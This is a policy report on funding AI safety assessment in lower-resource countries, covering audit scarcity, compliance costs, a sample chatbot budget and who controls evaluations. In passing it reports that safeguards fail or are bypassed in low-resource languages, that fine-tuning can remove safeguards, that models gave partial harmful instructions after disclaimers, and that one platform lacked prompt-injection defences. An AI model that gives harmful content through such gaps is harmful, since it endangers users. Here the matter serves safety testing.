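# International funding for AI safety assessment in lower-resource countries

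## Who assesses AI systems in lower-resource countries today

International funding for AI safety assessment would help organisations in lower-resource countries find out, and show others, whether the AI systems they build are safe to use. These countries, mostly low- and lower-middle-income, lack the money, skilled staff or computing power to do the work unaided. No dedicated fund appears to exist yet. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a broader fund for AI capacity-building, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). The closest working models come from other fields, such as ozone protection, climate and health.

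Public debate about AI safety focuses on frontier models, the most capable systems, which a few laboratories in the United States and China build. Most developers in lower-resource countries build smaller systems. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told Goldberg in *Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation on AI Safety* that risks also arise wherever people deploy AI without adequate safeguards or an understanding of the local context, and that countries differ widely in their capacity to assess those risks.

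### The developers and the work

A developer here means any organisation that builds an AI system or adapts an existing model into one. In lower-resource countries, it may be a start-up, a university group or a public agency, and it usually starts with a model made by someone else. Open-weight models make this possible because anyone can download their parameters, train them further on new data and run the result. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the UN's scientific panel on AI concluded in November 2026 that developers can adapt language models at modest cost with open models, rented computing power and carefully chosen local data.

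In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe thirteen AI systems that their organisation, the auditing group Eticas, assessed with the German development agency GIZ between 2022 and 2026. One estimates coffee yields in Uganda from field photographs. Another retrieves passages from a collection of documents and uses them to write farming advice for smallholders in Kenya and India. A third warns of landslides in Rwanda.

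The terms used in safety work are easier to tell apart with a single invented example. Suppose a start-up further trains an open-weight model on clinic leaflets and offers a chatbot that gives health advice in two local languages.

The start-up's safety plan is a written account of what could go wrong (a wrong dose, a missed emergency), which tests the start-up will run, what result would stop the release, and who decides. An assessment is a structured examination of the chatbot's risks or behaviour. For example, nurses who speak both languages might ask it several hundred questions and grade the answers. The start-up can do this itself, but if an independent body examines this particular chatbot and documents its findings, the assessment is also an audit.

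Compliance work is the documentation, testing, certification and reporting that a law, standard or commitment requires, and it can be done without changing a chatbot at all. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, covers an organisation's procedures and paperwork, so a start-up could be certified without ever having tested its product in a second language.

Assessment capacity is everything people need to run such tests and repeat them: the nurses, the questions, computing power, access to the model, and an institution that will still exist when the start-up switches to a new version.

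### How many systems outsiders have examined

Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed systems over ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They cite an inventory by Smart (2024) of 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

They reached the number by listing cases. Only work by outsiders qualifies, whether under contract or fully independent, and they leave out journalism, advocacy and reviews of a whole country's readiness for AI. The published audits they name are few enough to recite:

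- Eticas's own audit of Robot Laura, a system that predicts which patients in Brazilian hospitals will deteriorate;
- a University of Buenos Aires laboratory's reconstruction of a program that predicted adolescent pregnancies in Salta, Argentina;
- court-ordered examinations of facial recognition in Buenos Aires, which found queries on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list;
- three academic studies of commercial face- and speech-recognition services in India.

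Eticas completed two more audits, of a child-welfare model and a job-matching algorithm, but neither is public. They bring the total to eight, short of the paper's strictest figure of "ten to fifteen". GobLab, a group at a Chilean university, has assessed more than a dozen public-sector models, and Eticas assessed thirteen with GIZ. These two portfolios alone would exceed twenty if each system were counted separately, so the paper's looser total holds only if each portfolio counts as one case or is left out.

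The figure of 234 is also a poor denominator, because it covers only one region and the public record rarely shows whether a listed algorithm is still in use. Dividing one number by the other would therefore give a meaningless percentage.

The paper's publisher and first author also have a stake in its count. The paper mainly recommends that funders require independent evaluation, which is the business of its publisher, Eticas. Its first author discloses that she is president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. Auditors with this interest might overlook other people's work. But even if the count missed two cases for every one it included, the total would still be under sixty for five large regions in a decade, so cases are scarce even if the exact figure is unreliable.

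All six published audits come from Brazil, Argentina and India, which have larger universities and technology industries than most lower-resource countries. No fully published audit of a deployed system was found for Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard attribute the scarcity of assessors to a lack of funding. They argue that capacity follows demand, and that nobody with leverage over these systems has to examine them or pay someone else to. In *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a brief for the Partnership on AI (a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups), Dias puts more weight on shortages of resources and skills. The twenty practitioners she interviewed in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia described too little computing power, expensive training, few courses and a steady loss of skilled people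 to richer countries. Dias adds weak political will, in places where hunger or violence comes first. She uses "assurance" to mean assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy and communicating the result, though most of her interviewees said that few people in their regions use the term.

One interviewee said that mainly companies with international clients pay for assurance, and that they do so because of foreign rules such as the EU's AI Act. Galdon Clavell and Magaard explain that their own engagements are inexpensive because several hundred earlier audits and assessments taught them where to look, experience that a new team in Kampala or Dhaka lacks. If a fund simply paid for audits now, much of the money would probably go to firms in rich countries, since those firms have the staff. The United Kingdom alone had 524 suppliers of AI assurance in a 2024 government survey.

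### Why a test done elsewhere is not enough

Relying on tests already run by the model's maker or a safety institute in a rich country would be cheaper, but those tests did not cover the version of the model in the health chatbot, which the start-up has changed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, warns in its *Preliminary Report* of July that further training can weaken or remove a model's safeguards, and that the maker of an open-weight model cannot monitor how people use it.

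Researchers call a language low-resource when there is little machine-readable text to train on, however many people speak it. The panel states that current models produce unsafe outputs more readily in such languages than in English, citing Wang and colleagues (2024) on the safety of language models across languages and Nigatu and colleagues (2025) on machine translation in healthcare. The panel returned to the subject in its November 2026 brief. The UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, reports substantial performance gaps in many under-represented languages and says that users can get round safety protections more easily in some low-resource languages.

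A developer has to test for two separate failures. The chatbot may misunderstand a symptom in the second language and give poor advice. Or it may refuse a dangerous request in English but grant it in the second language, because its refusal training included very little of that language. According to Arab48's *الأمم المتحدة تحذر* (2026), the July report gives examples of the medical danger, in which machine translation confused one disease or treatment with another.

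Translating every question into English first, the natural workaround, cannot fully close the gap, according to Schlaepfer's commentary on the research, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap* (2026). He also notes that using models costs more in low-resource languages, because models split text in those languages into more pieces than the same content in English and providers usually charge by the piece. Testing models in those languages presumably costs more too.

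None of these statements gives the size of the gap, which surely varies by language, model and task. They are good reasons to test the chatbot in both its languages, but they are not enough to predict the results. In the health evidence that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI collects, health workers in Rwanda responded well to an AI application that translated to and from Kinyarwanda, while the studies that found better outcomes were in Kenya and used similar support in English. Neither the health workers' approval nor the English results show that the Kinyarwanda application improves patients' health.

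Places differ in more than language. The three Indian studies in the Eticas count found that commercial services that did well on Western test sets did much worse on Indian faces and voices. Dias gives the example of BBQ, a widely used set of questions that tests models for bias by age, race, religion and other traits but omits caste. Evaluators in India who wanted a usable version had to check the question templates by hand, add and remove some, have people confirm that the rest made sense locally, translate them into seven languages, check the translations and devise new measures before they could run any experiments.

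Some faults in AI systems show up only in local records. Eticas audited Robot Laura using 2,874 records from one hospital in southern Brazil. Among patients aged 18 to 39 whom the system had marked as likely to die in hospital, the prediction was correct for 67.9 per cent of the men and 39.3 per cent of the women. Results from one hospital cannot be generalised to all forty that used the system. But a laboratory abroad would not have found this difference, because it depends on how the model performs on these particular patients.

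Dias notes that many assurance tools work across countries, and GIZ and Eticas have published their assessment method, with templates and worked examples, for anyone to reuse. The only things a lower-resource country cannot import are test questions written with native speakers, people able to judge the answers, and data on what happened to the users.

### What money could build

The most direct use of a grant is to help developers assess and improve their own systems. In the GIZ assessments, the teams willingly shared their code, training data and models, and the problems were cheap to fix because most of the systems were new. For the Ugandan coffee system, the advice included balancing the number of men and women in the training data and removing farmers' identities before any public release. The capable team behind the farming-advice platform in Kenya and India had checked answers against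 curated questions and had people review sensitive topics, but it had no structured defence against prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model reads) and no plan for handling an AI-related incident. A modest grant could pay for both. The developer would still be assessing its own system, however, and a team that followed all the advice received no certificate or contract for doing so.

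Independent assessment requires local assessors, and some already work in these regions. Somos Civic Lab in Latin America is developing a form of adversarial testing that involves affected communities. AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, assesses AI safety with costly privacy techniques because it has little choice under data-protection law. Such groups need skilled people and computing power more than new methods. Dias cites HELM, a Stanford project that tested thirty models in 42 scenarios. It spent 38,001 US dollars on access to closed models and used about 19,500 hours of processor time on the open ones. Testing one chatbot in two languages would take a small fraction of that. Comparing several base models before a health ministry picks one would take more, though less than HELM did, and the assessor would have to repeat the comparison whenever the models change.

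Governments also need staff who can understand the assessors' reports. Few lower-resource countries have a body with that job, apart from Kenya, which has joined the international network of AI safety institutes. Budgets are small even in the larger developing economies. Dias puts initial public allocations for AI trust and safety at about 2 million US dollars in India and 7 million in Brazil, compared with 65 million for the British institute in 2025.

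In an unpublished audit, Eticas examined a child-welfare model that scored 3.9 million children in a Latin American country each month and flagged the highest-scoring 5 per cent. The model's developers reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.94, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen child who had the predicted outcome above a randomly chosen child who did not. That outcome, entry into a protection programme that separates the child from the family, happened to about 3 in 1,000 children. At the threshold in use, the model flagged 73 per cent of the children who had this outcome. On those figures, 1,000 children would yield some fifty alerts, about two of them for children who were later separated from their families. An official who sees only the 0.94 will trust the alerts far too much, and may overlook a child the model failed to flag.

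Eticas carried out this audit for the responsible ministry, at the prompting of the international institution that financed the model. Eticas delivered the report in March 2020. Neither the ministry nor the institution published it, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard cannot say whether the ministry adopted any of the recommendations.

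## What safety work costs a developer, and who should bear it

The start-up with the health chatbot could spend anywhere from a few thousand to several hundred thousand euros on safety work, depending mainly on whom it has to satisfy. Testing whether the chatbot gives dangerous advice is fairly cheap, but building the management system that a certifier requires can cost more than building the chatbot.

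### Which duties reach the developer

A developer's first legal obligations at home usually come from older laws, such as those on data protection, consumer protection and medical products. These laws can make testing more expensive, as with AICE Africa's costly privacy techniques in Kenya. The developer then has to check in each country whether a law specific to AI adds further requirements.

The EU's AI Act applies to developers abroad once they sell into the EU. The European Commission explains in its answers on general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks) that the rules bind anyone who places such a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The same article of the Act covers AI systems such as the chatbot. A start-up that serves only patients in its own country has no obligations under the Act.

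The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and the EU has just postponed them through the AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, education and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The stand-alone date had been 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). In the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the legislators admit that late technical standards and late national preparations had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Developers budgeting for 2028 therefore have to estimate the cost of meeting standards that are still unfinished.

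The rules that apply to the chatbot depend on what the start-up claims it is for. If it offers general health information, it probably falls in the class that the law firm CMS calls limited risk, and the start-up's main duty, in force since 2 August 2026, is to tell users that they are dealing with an AI system. Systems that generate text must also mark their output in machine-readable form, though those already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to comply. If the start-up markets the chatbot for diagnosing illness or choosing treatment, it may well count as a medical device under EU law, which would add the high-risk duties. Small firms often cannot tell which of these regimes applies to them, according to the white paper *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), which draws on interviews with companies.

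The EU offers small firms some relief, including simpler documentation and lower assessment fees, though White & Case warn that many of the substantive requirements remain. The provision on the European Commission's *Article 62* page also gives small firms priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test a system under a regulator's supervision, but only if they have a registered office or branch in the EU. A start-up in Kampala without one would not get priority. Member states have until 2 August 2027 to open these sandboxes, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

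Buyers can demand safety work before any legislature does. A foreign client or a hospital group may insist on certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary AI management standard. *ISO 42001 vs NIST AI RMF*, a guide by the consultancy Elevate Consult, says that the standard's annex has 38 controls and that certification takes six to twelve months, ending with an outside audit. Consultancies earn money from this work, so the time estimate deserves some caution.

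Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of no major funder of AI in these regions that makes independent evaluation a binding condition. They add that the World Bank's Environmental and Social Framework, its rules for preventing harm from the projects it finances, contains no reference to AI. In the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, leading companies that build the most capable models promised to support outside testing, but the commitments do not cover start-ups that adapt those models.

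### What each piece of work costs

The most detailed public estimate is old and European. For the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (2021), researchers listed the activities that each planned requirement would involve, took time estimates for them from tables of the German Federal Statistical Office, and checked the results with experts and companies. For one high-risk system that cost 170,000 euros to develop, they arrived at:

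- 2,763 euros for work on training data;
- 4,390 euros for documents and records;
- 3,627 euros for information to users;
- 7,764 euros for human oversight;
- 10,733 euros for robustness and accuracy.

The total is 29,277 euros, or 17 per cent of the development cost. It excludes fees for lawyers and consultants, whom a small firm subject to foreign law is likely to need. The researchers also based their estimate on a draft of the law, before chatbots built on language models were widely used, so they had no reason to include tests in several languages or defences against prompt injection.

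A quality management system costs far more. This is the set of written procedures by which a firm controls design, testing and complaints. The European Commission's researchers estimate that it costs 193,000 to 330,000 euros to set up and 71,400 euros a year to maintain. A start-up with one chatbot can't spread that cost across several products, as a firm with a wider range can.

Assessors' prices are harder to find because many firms quote them only on request, but the British standards body BSI publishes its own. Its *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) lists an application fee of 6,535 euros, 2,390 euros a day for auditing a quality management system, and 4,356 euros a day, for at least three days, for reviewing documentation, data sets and models. An annual fee starts at 2,720 euros, and the smallest firms get 20 per cent off all fees. BSI published the list in October 2025, while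 it was still seeking the designation it needs to assess systems under the Act. Most developers of stand-alone high-risk systems may assess themselves, so these fees matter mainly for medical devices and other regulated products.

At the low end, one New York auditor charges 1,950 dollars for the bias audit that the city requires of hiring software, while larger firms charge tens of thousands for complicated cases, according to a page on that auditor's own website, *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?* (Langley, 2026). This audit is narrow. It compares how often the software selects people from different groups, and as Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out, a system can pass on these totals and still fail particular groups at particular decisions. A broader review takes much longer. Gradient Institute, an Australian non-profit, allows four to six weeks for examining an organisation's AI governance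 alone, according to its *Audit / Assessment* page.

### A budget for the health chatbot

The budget below covers the first year of a chatbot that the start-up releases only in its own country, in two languages, with one outside assessment. It assumes that each member of the start-up's staff costs 100 euros a day, and each nurse or native-speaking tester 50. Wages vary widely between lower-resource countries, so anyone using the table should first replace these figures with local ones.

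| Item | Work | Cost (euros) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | 15 staff days | 1,500 | Assumed |
| Safety plan | 10 staff days | 1,000 | Assumed |
| Test data in local languages | Nurses write and check 600 questions, then grade the answers: 50 days | 2,500 | Assumed |
| Model and computing access | Rented processors for repeated test runs | 500 | Assumed |
| Outside assessor | Three days' review, plus 20 days of separate native-speaking testers | 11,454 | Review: BSI's 2025 price less 20 per cent (10,454). Testers: assumed (1,000) |
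| Fixes | 20 staff days | 2,000 | Assumed |
| Documentation | 15 staff days | 1,500 | Assumed |
| Certification | None in the first year | 0 | Assumed |
| Monitoring after release | Each month, two nurse days reading a sample of conversations and one staff day | 2,400 | Assumed |
| **Total** | | **22,854** | |

Only one price in the table comes from a published list, and it makes up nearly half the total. If a local assessor did the review in ten days at 200 euros a day, the total would fall to 14,400 euros. If local wages were twice as high and BSI's price stayed the same, it would rise to 34,754 euros. The documentation figure is also a guess. The European estimate for records and user information together is 8,017 euros, over five times as much, but that is for a system that faces much stricter rules.

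The first round of language tests costs 3,000 euros, including computing. When the start-up switches to a new version of the base model, it can reuse the questions, and running and grading them again costs about 1,125 euros. If it shared the questions, a second start-up working in the same languages could also save most of the cost of writing them. A nurse would still have to add questions for anything the second chatbot does differently.

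Selling the same chatbot in the EU as a medical device would cost much more. If the assessor spent three days on the quality management system, BSI would charge 29,493 euros, or 23,594 after the discount, including its application fee, the minimum review of documentation and models, and the lowest annual fee. This total includes the review already in the table, but not the rest of a medical-device approval. The start-up would also need to set up the quality management system first, which costs more than eight times the whole budget above, even at the low end of the European estimate. Lower wages would reduce this considerably, but a team of five or six people would still have to write and follow procedures meant for much larger firms.

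The cost of ISO/IEC 42001 certification probably lies between the two. One engineer working on it half-time for nine months would put in about 95 days, which would cost about 9,500 euros at the wage assumed here, before the certifier's fee.

### Which part of the bill is extra

A fund does not have to cover everything a developer spends on safety. The Multilateral Fund, which helps poorer countries phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, pays "incremental costs", and this approach would be fairly easy to apply to AI. The incremental cost of a safety requirement is what the developer spends with the requirement in place, minus what it would have spent without it.

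The difference can be large. When the Centre for Data Innovation, a think-tank, said that the AI Act would cost Europe's economy more than 30 billion euros, it seems to have applied the 17 per cent to all spending on AI. CEPS, the Brussels think-tank that had led the cost study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the main duties would cover only about a tenth of systems, and that firms already do some of the work, such as checking accuracy, because a product that fails is hard to sell. CEPS was defending its own study, but it was plainly right on this point. The study estimated that existing practice, together with learning over time, would cut the cost per system by about 36 per cent by 2025, from 29,277 euros to roughly 18,700. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) takes the same approach for much larger developers, counting only the incremental costs of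 evaluation, documentation and quality management for the most advanced general-purpose models.

The definition is harder to apply to real firms, because a developer may need some of the tests anyway. No competent start-up would release a health chatbot without asking it some questions in both languages. If this one would have asked 200 of the 600 questions in the budget, a fund should pay for the other 400, about 1,670 euros. But the fund can't observe what would have happened, and the start-up has an incentive to say it would have tested nothing. Basing grants on each firm's own plans would also give the most money to the least careful firms, since a competitor that truly planned no testing could collect the full 2,500 euros.

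A fund can avoid this by setting one baseline for everybody, such as the tests that a competent developer of health software would normally run, and paying only for what goes beyond it. This works for firms with some money, but not for a university group that knows which tests it needs and has no money for any of them. Without the grant, that group would have spent nothing, so the whole cost is incremental even though the tests are basic. A sensible rule would therefore apply the common baseline to companies and waive it for applicants who can show that they have no budget to draw on.

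A profitable firm may face a real extra cost and still be able to pay it. Suppose certification costs a firm 23,594 euros and wins it a contract that earns 40,000. A grant would only add to its profit. If the contract is likely but the cash comes late, a loan would work as well as a grant. The case for a subsidy is stronger if the firm agrees to publish its test questions, because its competitors would benefit from work it had paid for. Without a subsidy, it would have good commercial reasons to keep the questions to itself.

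A safety grant can also free a developer's own money for other work. A developer that had set aside 10,000 euros for testing can accept a grant for the same tests and spend its own money on training a more capable model. The definition rules this out, because planned spending is not incremental, but a fund sees only the plans that applicants choose to show it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) warns of a related problem, that international support can increase risk if it widens access to systems with dangerous capabilities or makes competition between developers less safe. The danger is small for the health chatbot, since 10,000 euros buys a little more tuning and nothing close to a frontier model. It would be greater for a well-funded company asking for large amounts of computing power, because the processors that run a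 test can also train a model. Paying the nurses and the assessor directly would leave much less to divert, but it wouldn't recover money that the developer had already saved.

### The case for paying across borders

One argument for having taxpayers or donors in other countries pay part of the cost is that AI's harms and benefits cross borders. On the gravest risks, *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argues that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could help determine whether highly capable AI causes a global catastrophe, because they may host supercomputers and data centres, supply the people whose feedback trains models, and be home to developers who adapt powerful open models. This argument concerns systems far more capable than a health chatbot. If the chatbot recommends the wrong dose, the person harmed will almost certainly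 live in the country where the start-up released it.

For ordinary systems, knowledge from safety work spreads across borders more readily than harm does. Many languages have speakers in several countries, so one set of test questions can serve all of them. If the start-up finds a fault in the base model, such as a refusal that works in English but fails in the second language, that finding matters to everyone who uses the model. The start-up gains little from sharing its test questions or findings, which is the standard reason for public funding. This supports foreign funding for published test sets and fault reports, but gives foreign funders no particular reason to pay for a private audit that nobody else will read.

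A second argument is that it seems unfair to set expensive conditions for others and leave them with the bill. Uganda has no vote on the EU AI Act, and almost all the recognised accreditation bodies behind ISO/IEC 42001 are in rich countries, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard note. Still, the Act binds only those who choose to sell in the EU, and exporters everywhere have to meet the safety rules of the countries they sell to. European patients are entitled to a tested product whatever the maker's income. A grant for EU compliance would also go to the firms most likely to earn foreign revenue. The argument is stronger when a ministry or hospital at home copies a foreign standard into its own tenders, because the start-up then has to meet it to serve its own country.

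The small size of these markets is a better argument for funding. Three assessors working 220 days a year, at ten days per system, need 66 paid assessments a year to stay fully employed. The earlier count was fewer than twenty published cases in ten years across five large regions. Even a much larger number of unpublished assessments would hardly support one such team in every country. Without steady work the assessors leave, and the next developer who wants a review has to pay BSI's prices or go without. A fund could keep a regional team employed until laws and buyers create enough demand. Grants that developers can spend on any assessor, at home or abroad, would not do this.

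All of these arguments also depend on the home government being unable to pay. That is plausible in the poorest countries but less so in Brazil, whose national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, less than 0.5% of that goes to oversight and governance, a share Brazil could double for about $20 million. An international fund that paid for Brazilian audits would be making up for the Brazilian government's choice to spend so little on oversight.

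### Should developers pay for themselves?

The usual principle is that whoever sells a product pays to make it safe. If a firm cannot afford to test a chatbot that gives medical advice, perhaps it should not release the chatbot. This seems right for a profitable company, even in a poor country. Subsidizing such a company's testing would make safety look like an optional extra that somebody else pays for.

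The principle works less well where nobody enforces it. In a country without an active regulator, a start-up that can't afford tests may release its chatbot untested, and patients bear the risk. The principle also works less well for developers with nothing to sell, such as some public agencies and university groups. A fund could respect the principle and still be useful by paying for the shared language tests and the assessor, and asking companies to pay for their own risk analysis, safety plan and fixes, which come to 4,500 euros in the budget above. A company that can't afford that will probably struggle to maintain a medical product.

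### Do the gravest risks lie elsewhere?

Others would rather spend the money on frontier laboratories, whose models could contribute to disasters that no health chatbot could cause. The strength of this objection depends on how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones, which they still trail as of October 2026. While only a closed model has a dangerous capability, its owner controls who can use it, and grants to developers in lower-resource countries do not reduce that risk. Once an open-weight model reaches the same level, anyone in any country can download it and train away its safeguards.

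A short lag between frontier and open models leaves governments little time to prepare. If certifying one firm's procedures takes six to twelve months, training a national team of assessors surely takes longer. A government that starts hiring only after a frontier laboratory reports a dangerous capability may have nobody ready when an open model reaches the same level. This is a fair reason to fund public assessors who can test new open-weight models in local languages, where safeguards are often weaker.

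Catastrophic risk is a poor reason to pay for the health chatbot's safety plan. Someone who wants to strip a model's safeguards will not apply for a grant to document the risks, and an open-weight model is best tested for dangerous capabilities before its maker releases it. The objection is therefore right that most of the money for preventing catastrophic risk belongs with frontier laboratories and the makers of open models. Funding for the chatbot's tests has to be justified as health spending.

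### Would the aid do more good elsewhere?

Safety work competes with other health spending. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, according to the World Bank figure that Dennis and colleagues cite, and a clinic could buy a lot of medicine with 22,854 euros. Whether the chatbot is a better use of that money depends largely on how many people use it. The budget comes to about 46 cents per user with 50,000 users, but nearly 23 euros with 1,000, when medicine is probably the better purchase. If testing and repair spared a hypothetical one user in 10,000 a serious harm, the larger service would prevent five such harms at about 4,600 euros each. Nobody can know the real rate before testing. A fund that had to justify this spending over medicine would choose systems with many users and serious consequences, and would turn down most pilot projects.

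The comparison also changes if the money comes out of what donors already spend on AI. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that dedicated funding for AI in development is 350 to 600 million dollars a year, mostly from about a dozen institutions, and they want each project's budget to cover evaluation. Two per cent of that funding would be 7 to 12 million dollars, enough for about 300 to 525 budgets like the one above if a euro is counted as a dollar. Donors would then choose between slightly fewer AI projects with testing and slightly more without it, and for a system that advises patients the first seems clearly better. The spending is much harder to justify where donors would otherwise give the same money to vaccines.

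### Charging the large providers

Large AI companies could pay instead. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that frontier companies contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund. Based on the paper's spending figures of 19 to 100 billion dollars for each leading company, each would contribute roughly 10 to 50 million dollars. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors so that no company hires its own. The paper cites Enron as a warning, because Enron's auditor earned millions in consulting fees from the company it was supposed to check. The plan is not specific to the EU. It would begin as a voluntary industry scheme, which the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, would help to start.

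Even the smallest contribution, 10 million dollars, equals more than 400 chatbot budgets. The companies can afford it, so the objection about aid does not apply to them. They also profit from models whose faults developers elsewhere have to find and work around.

But the plan pays for tests of general-purpose models, not of the systems that others build with them. The EU's public arrangements have the same focus. A regulation in force since 10 August 2026, which the Future of Life Institute hosts as *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, governs how the Commission evaluates general-purpose models and appoints independent experts to help. Tests of a base model in the chatbot's two languages would help the start-up choose a better model, but the adapted chatbot would still be untested.

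Extending the charge to adapted systems would raise a question of fairness. A company that sells access to its model earns something from every chatbot built on it, so it seems reasonable to ask it to help pay for assessing them. But a company that gives away an open-weight model may earn nothing from a start-up that downloads it, and might respond to a charge by not releasing its next model, which would hurt the developers the fund is meant to help. How to raise the money, by levy or otherwise, is a separate question from who should pay.

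Funding from a single provider also makes a developer dependent on that provider. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership that offers grants, model credits and technical support to health, education and economic programmes in low- and middle-income countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard welcome its ambition but worry that many services will depend on one commercial model and be judged by the vendor's own benchmarks, with no certainty about what happens when the subsidised access ends. They ask for independent evaluation and for test sets that work with any model. The chatbot's 600 questions would meet that request, provided that the start-up, not the model's supplier, decides who may use them.

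## Who carries out the assessment and who controls it

Nurses in Kampala could write all 600 test questions for a start-up's chatbot while a laboratory in London sets the pass mark, runs the model and keeps the answers. The nurses would take part in the assessment but not control it, and they could not repeat it after the start-up switched to a new model. A fund could pay generously for arrangements like this and leave a country no better able to assess AI.

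### What control consists of

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) provides a framework for describing such arrangements. Its four parts are power, access, adequacy and independence, and power divides into two kinds of authority.

Design authority belongs to whoever decides which harms to assess, chooses the tasks and scoring rules, and writes up the findings. Some people hold only a small share of it, like the nurses in the example, who contribute questions within rules the laboratory sets. Infrastructure authority belongs to whoever controls the computing power, data, money and access to models.

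Access means the terms on which an assessor gets these resources, including how long they last and whether the assessor runs the model or only sees its answers. Adequacy covers how rigorous a test is and how well it suits the place where people use the system. Independence results from the other parts combined. An independent assessor can choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and continue testing later versions without anyone's approval.

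Who designs an assessment matters because people disagree about what counts as a safety problem. Orembo (2026) writes in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that most international work measures what powerful models can do, such as deceive people or help with cyberattacks. Many of the harms she sees in Africa arise later, for instance when a credit score shuts out informal workers or a welfare system offers no appeal. A model can pass every frontier test and still cause such harm, and an assessor who is only allowed to translate someone else's questions will probably never look for it.

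### Twelve African projects

Adan and her co-authors searched academic databases, policy reports and public code repositories for African AI evaluations from November 2022 to December 2025. They examined 47 of more than 200 sources in detail and selected twelve projects. Each project had assessed something identifiable, concerned African languages, institutions, users or settings, and had enough documentation to answer questions about at least two parts of the framework. Three researchers coded every project separately and resolved their differences by discussion, but did not report how often they had initially agreed.

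| Who designed the test | Who controlled the resources | Projects | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Outsiders | Joint test of models in ten languages; study of cultural bias in medical language models; study of fetal ultrasound | None in the first; not assessed in the others |
| Shared | Outsiders | Joint test of AI agents | Minimal |
| Africans | Outsiders | Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench, three test sets in African languages | Partial |
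| Africans | Partly Africans | InkubaLM, a small language model | Partial |
| Africans | Africans | Sunbird AI's speech recognition; SAfriSenti, which classifies the sentiment of tweets | High |
| Africans | None needed | Critique of a medical test set; review of AI in universities | In their analysis only |

Adan and colleagues conclude that control over design alone never took a team beyond partial independence.

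Computing power was often the smaller obstacle. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, needed about 20 hours on high-end processors, which a Hewlett Foundation grant paid for. The South African universities behind SAfriSenti used their own computers, volunteers and some paid cloud services. In the ultrasound study, hospitals in five African countries collected scans from 120 patients. Researchers in Barcelona did all the analysis and trained their model on a single ordinary graphics card. Giving each hospital the same card would have changed little unless the hospital also had people trained to use it and a say in the design.

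The table makes the conclusion look stronger than it is. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that part of the conclusion follows from their definitions, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Their coding also seems inconsistent. They say they treat charitable grants as under the assessor's control and free credits from technology companies as partly so. Yet they code Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench, which ran largely on such credits, as wholly dependent on outsiders, but not InkubaLM, which also ran on credits. If all four belonged in the "partly" row, no project that ran models would support the claim about design alone.

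The sample is also small and covers only projects that left a public record. But regardless of the coding, none of the twelve projects documented having secured computing power beyond the current project.

A fund should interpret "high" in the table carefully, because it mainly means independence from whoever supplies the resources. A developer can receive this rating while testing its own models, as Sunbird AI did with speech models it had trained.

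### Kenya's AI safety institute

Kenya has taken on more of the work without gaining control of the equipment. When the international network of AI safety institutes launched in the United States, Kenya joined it to develop tests with other governments. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, represented it at the launch, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. Kenya remains the network's only African member.

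The network has published three joint tests. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes examined a large open-weight model, Llama 3.1. The American institute compared 14 languages and found that the model did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba. The report mentions no African role in that analysis.

Kenya took part in the second test, in February 2025. Singapore's institute ran two open-weight models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. Kenyan staff graded the answers in Kiswahili (Swahili) and wrote the analysis for that language, but Singapore wrote the grading guide and built the tool that calculated the scores. The two models' results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points. The models sometimes added a disclaimer and then gave part of a harmful instruction.

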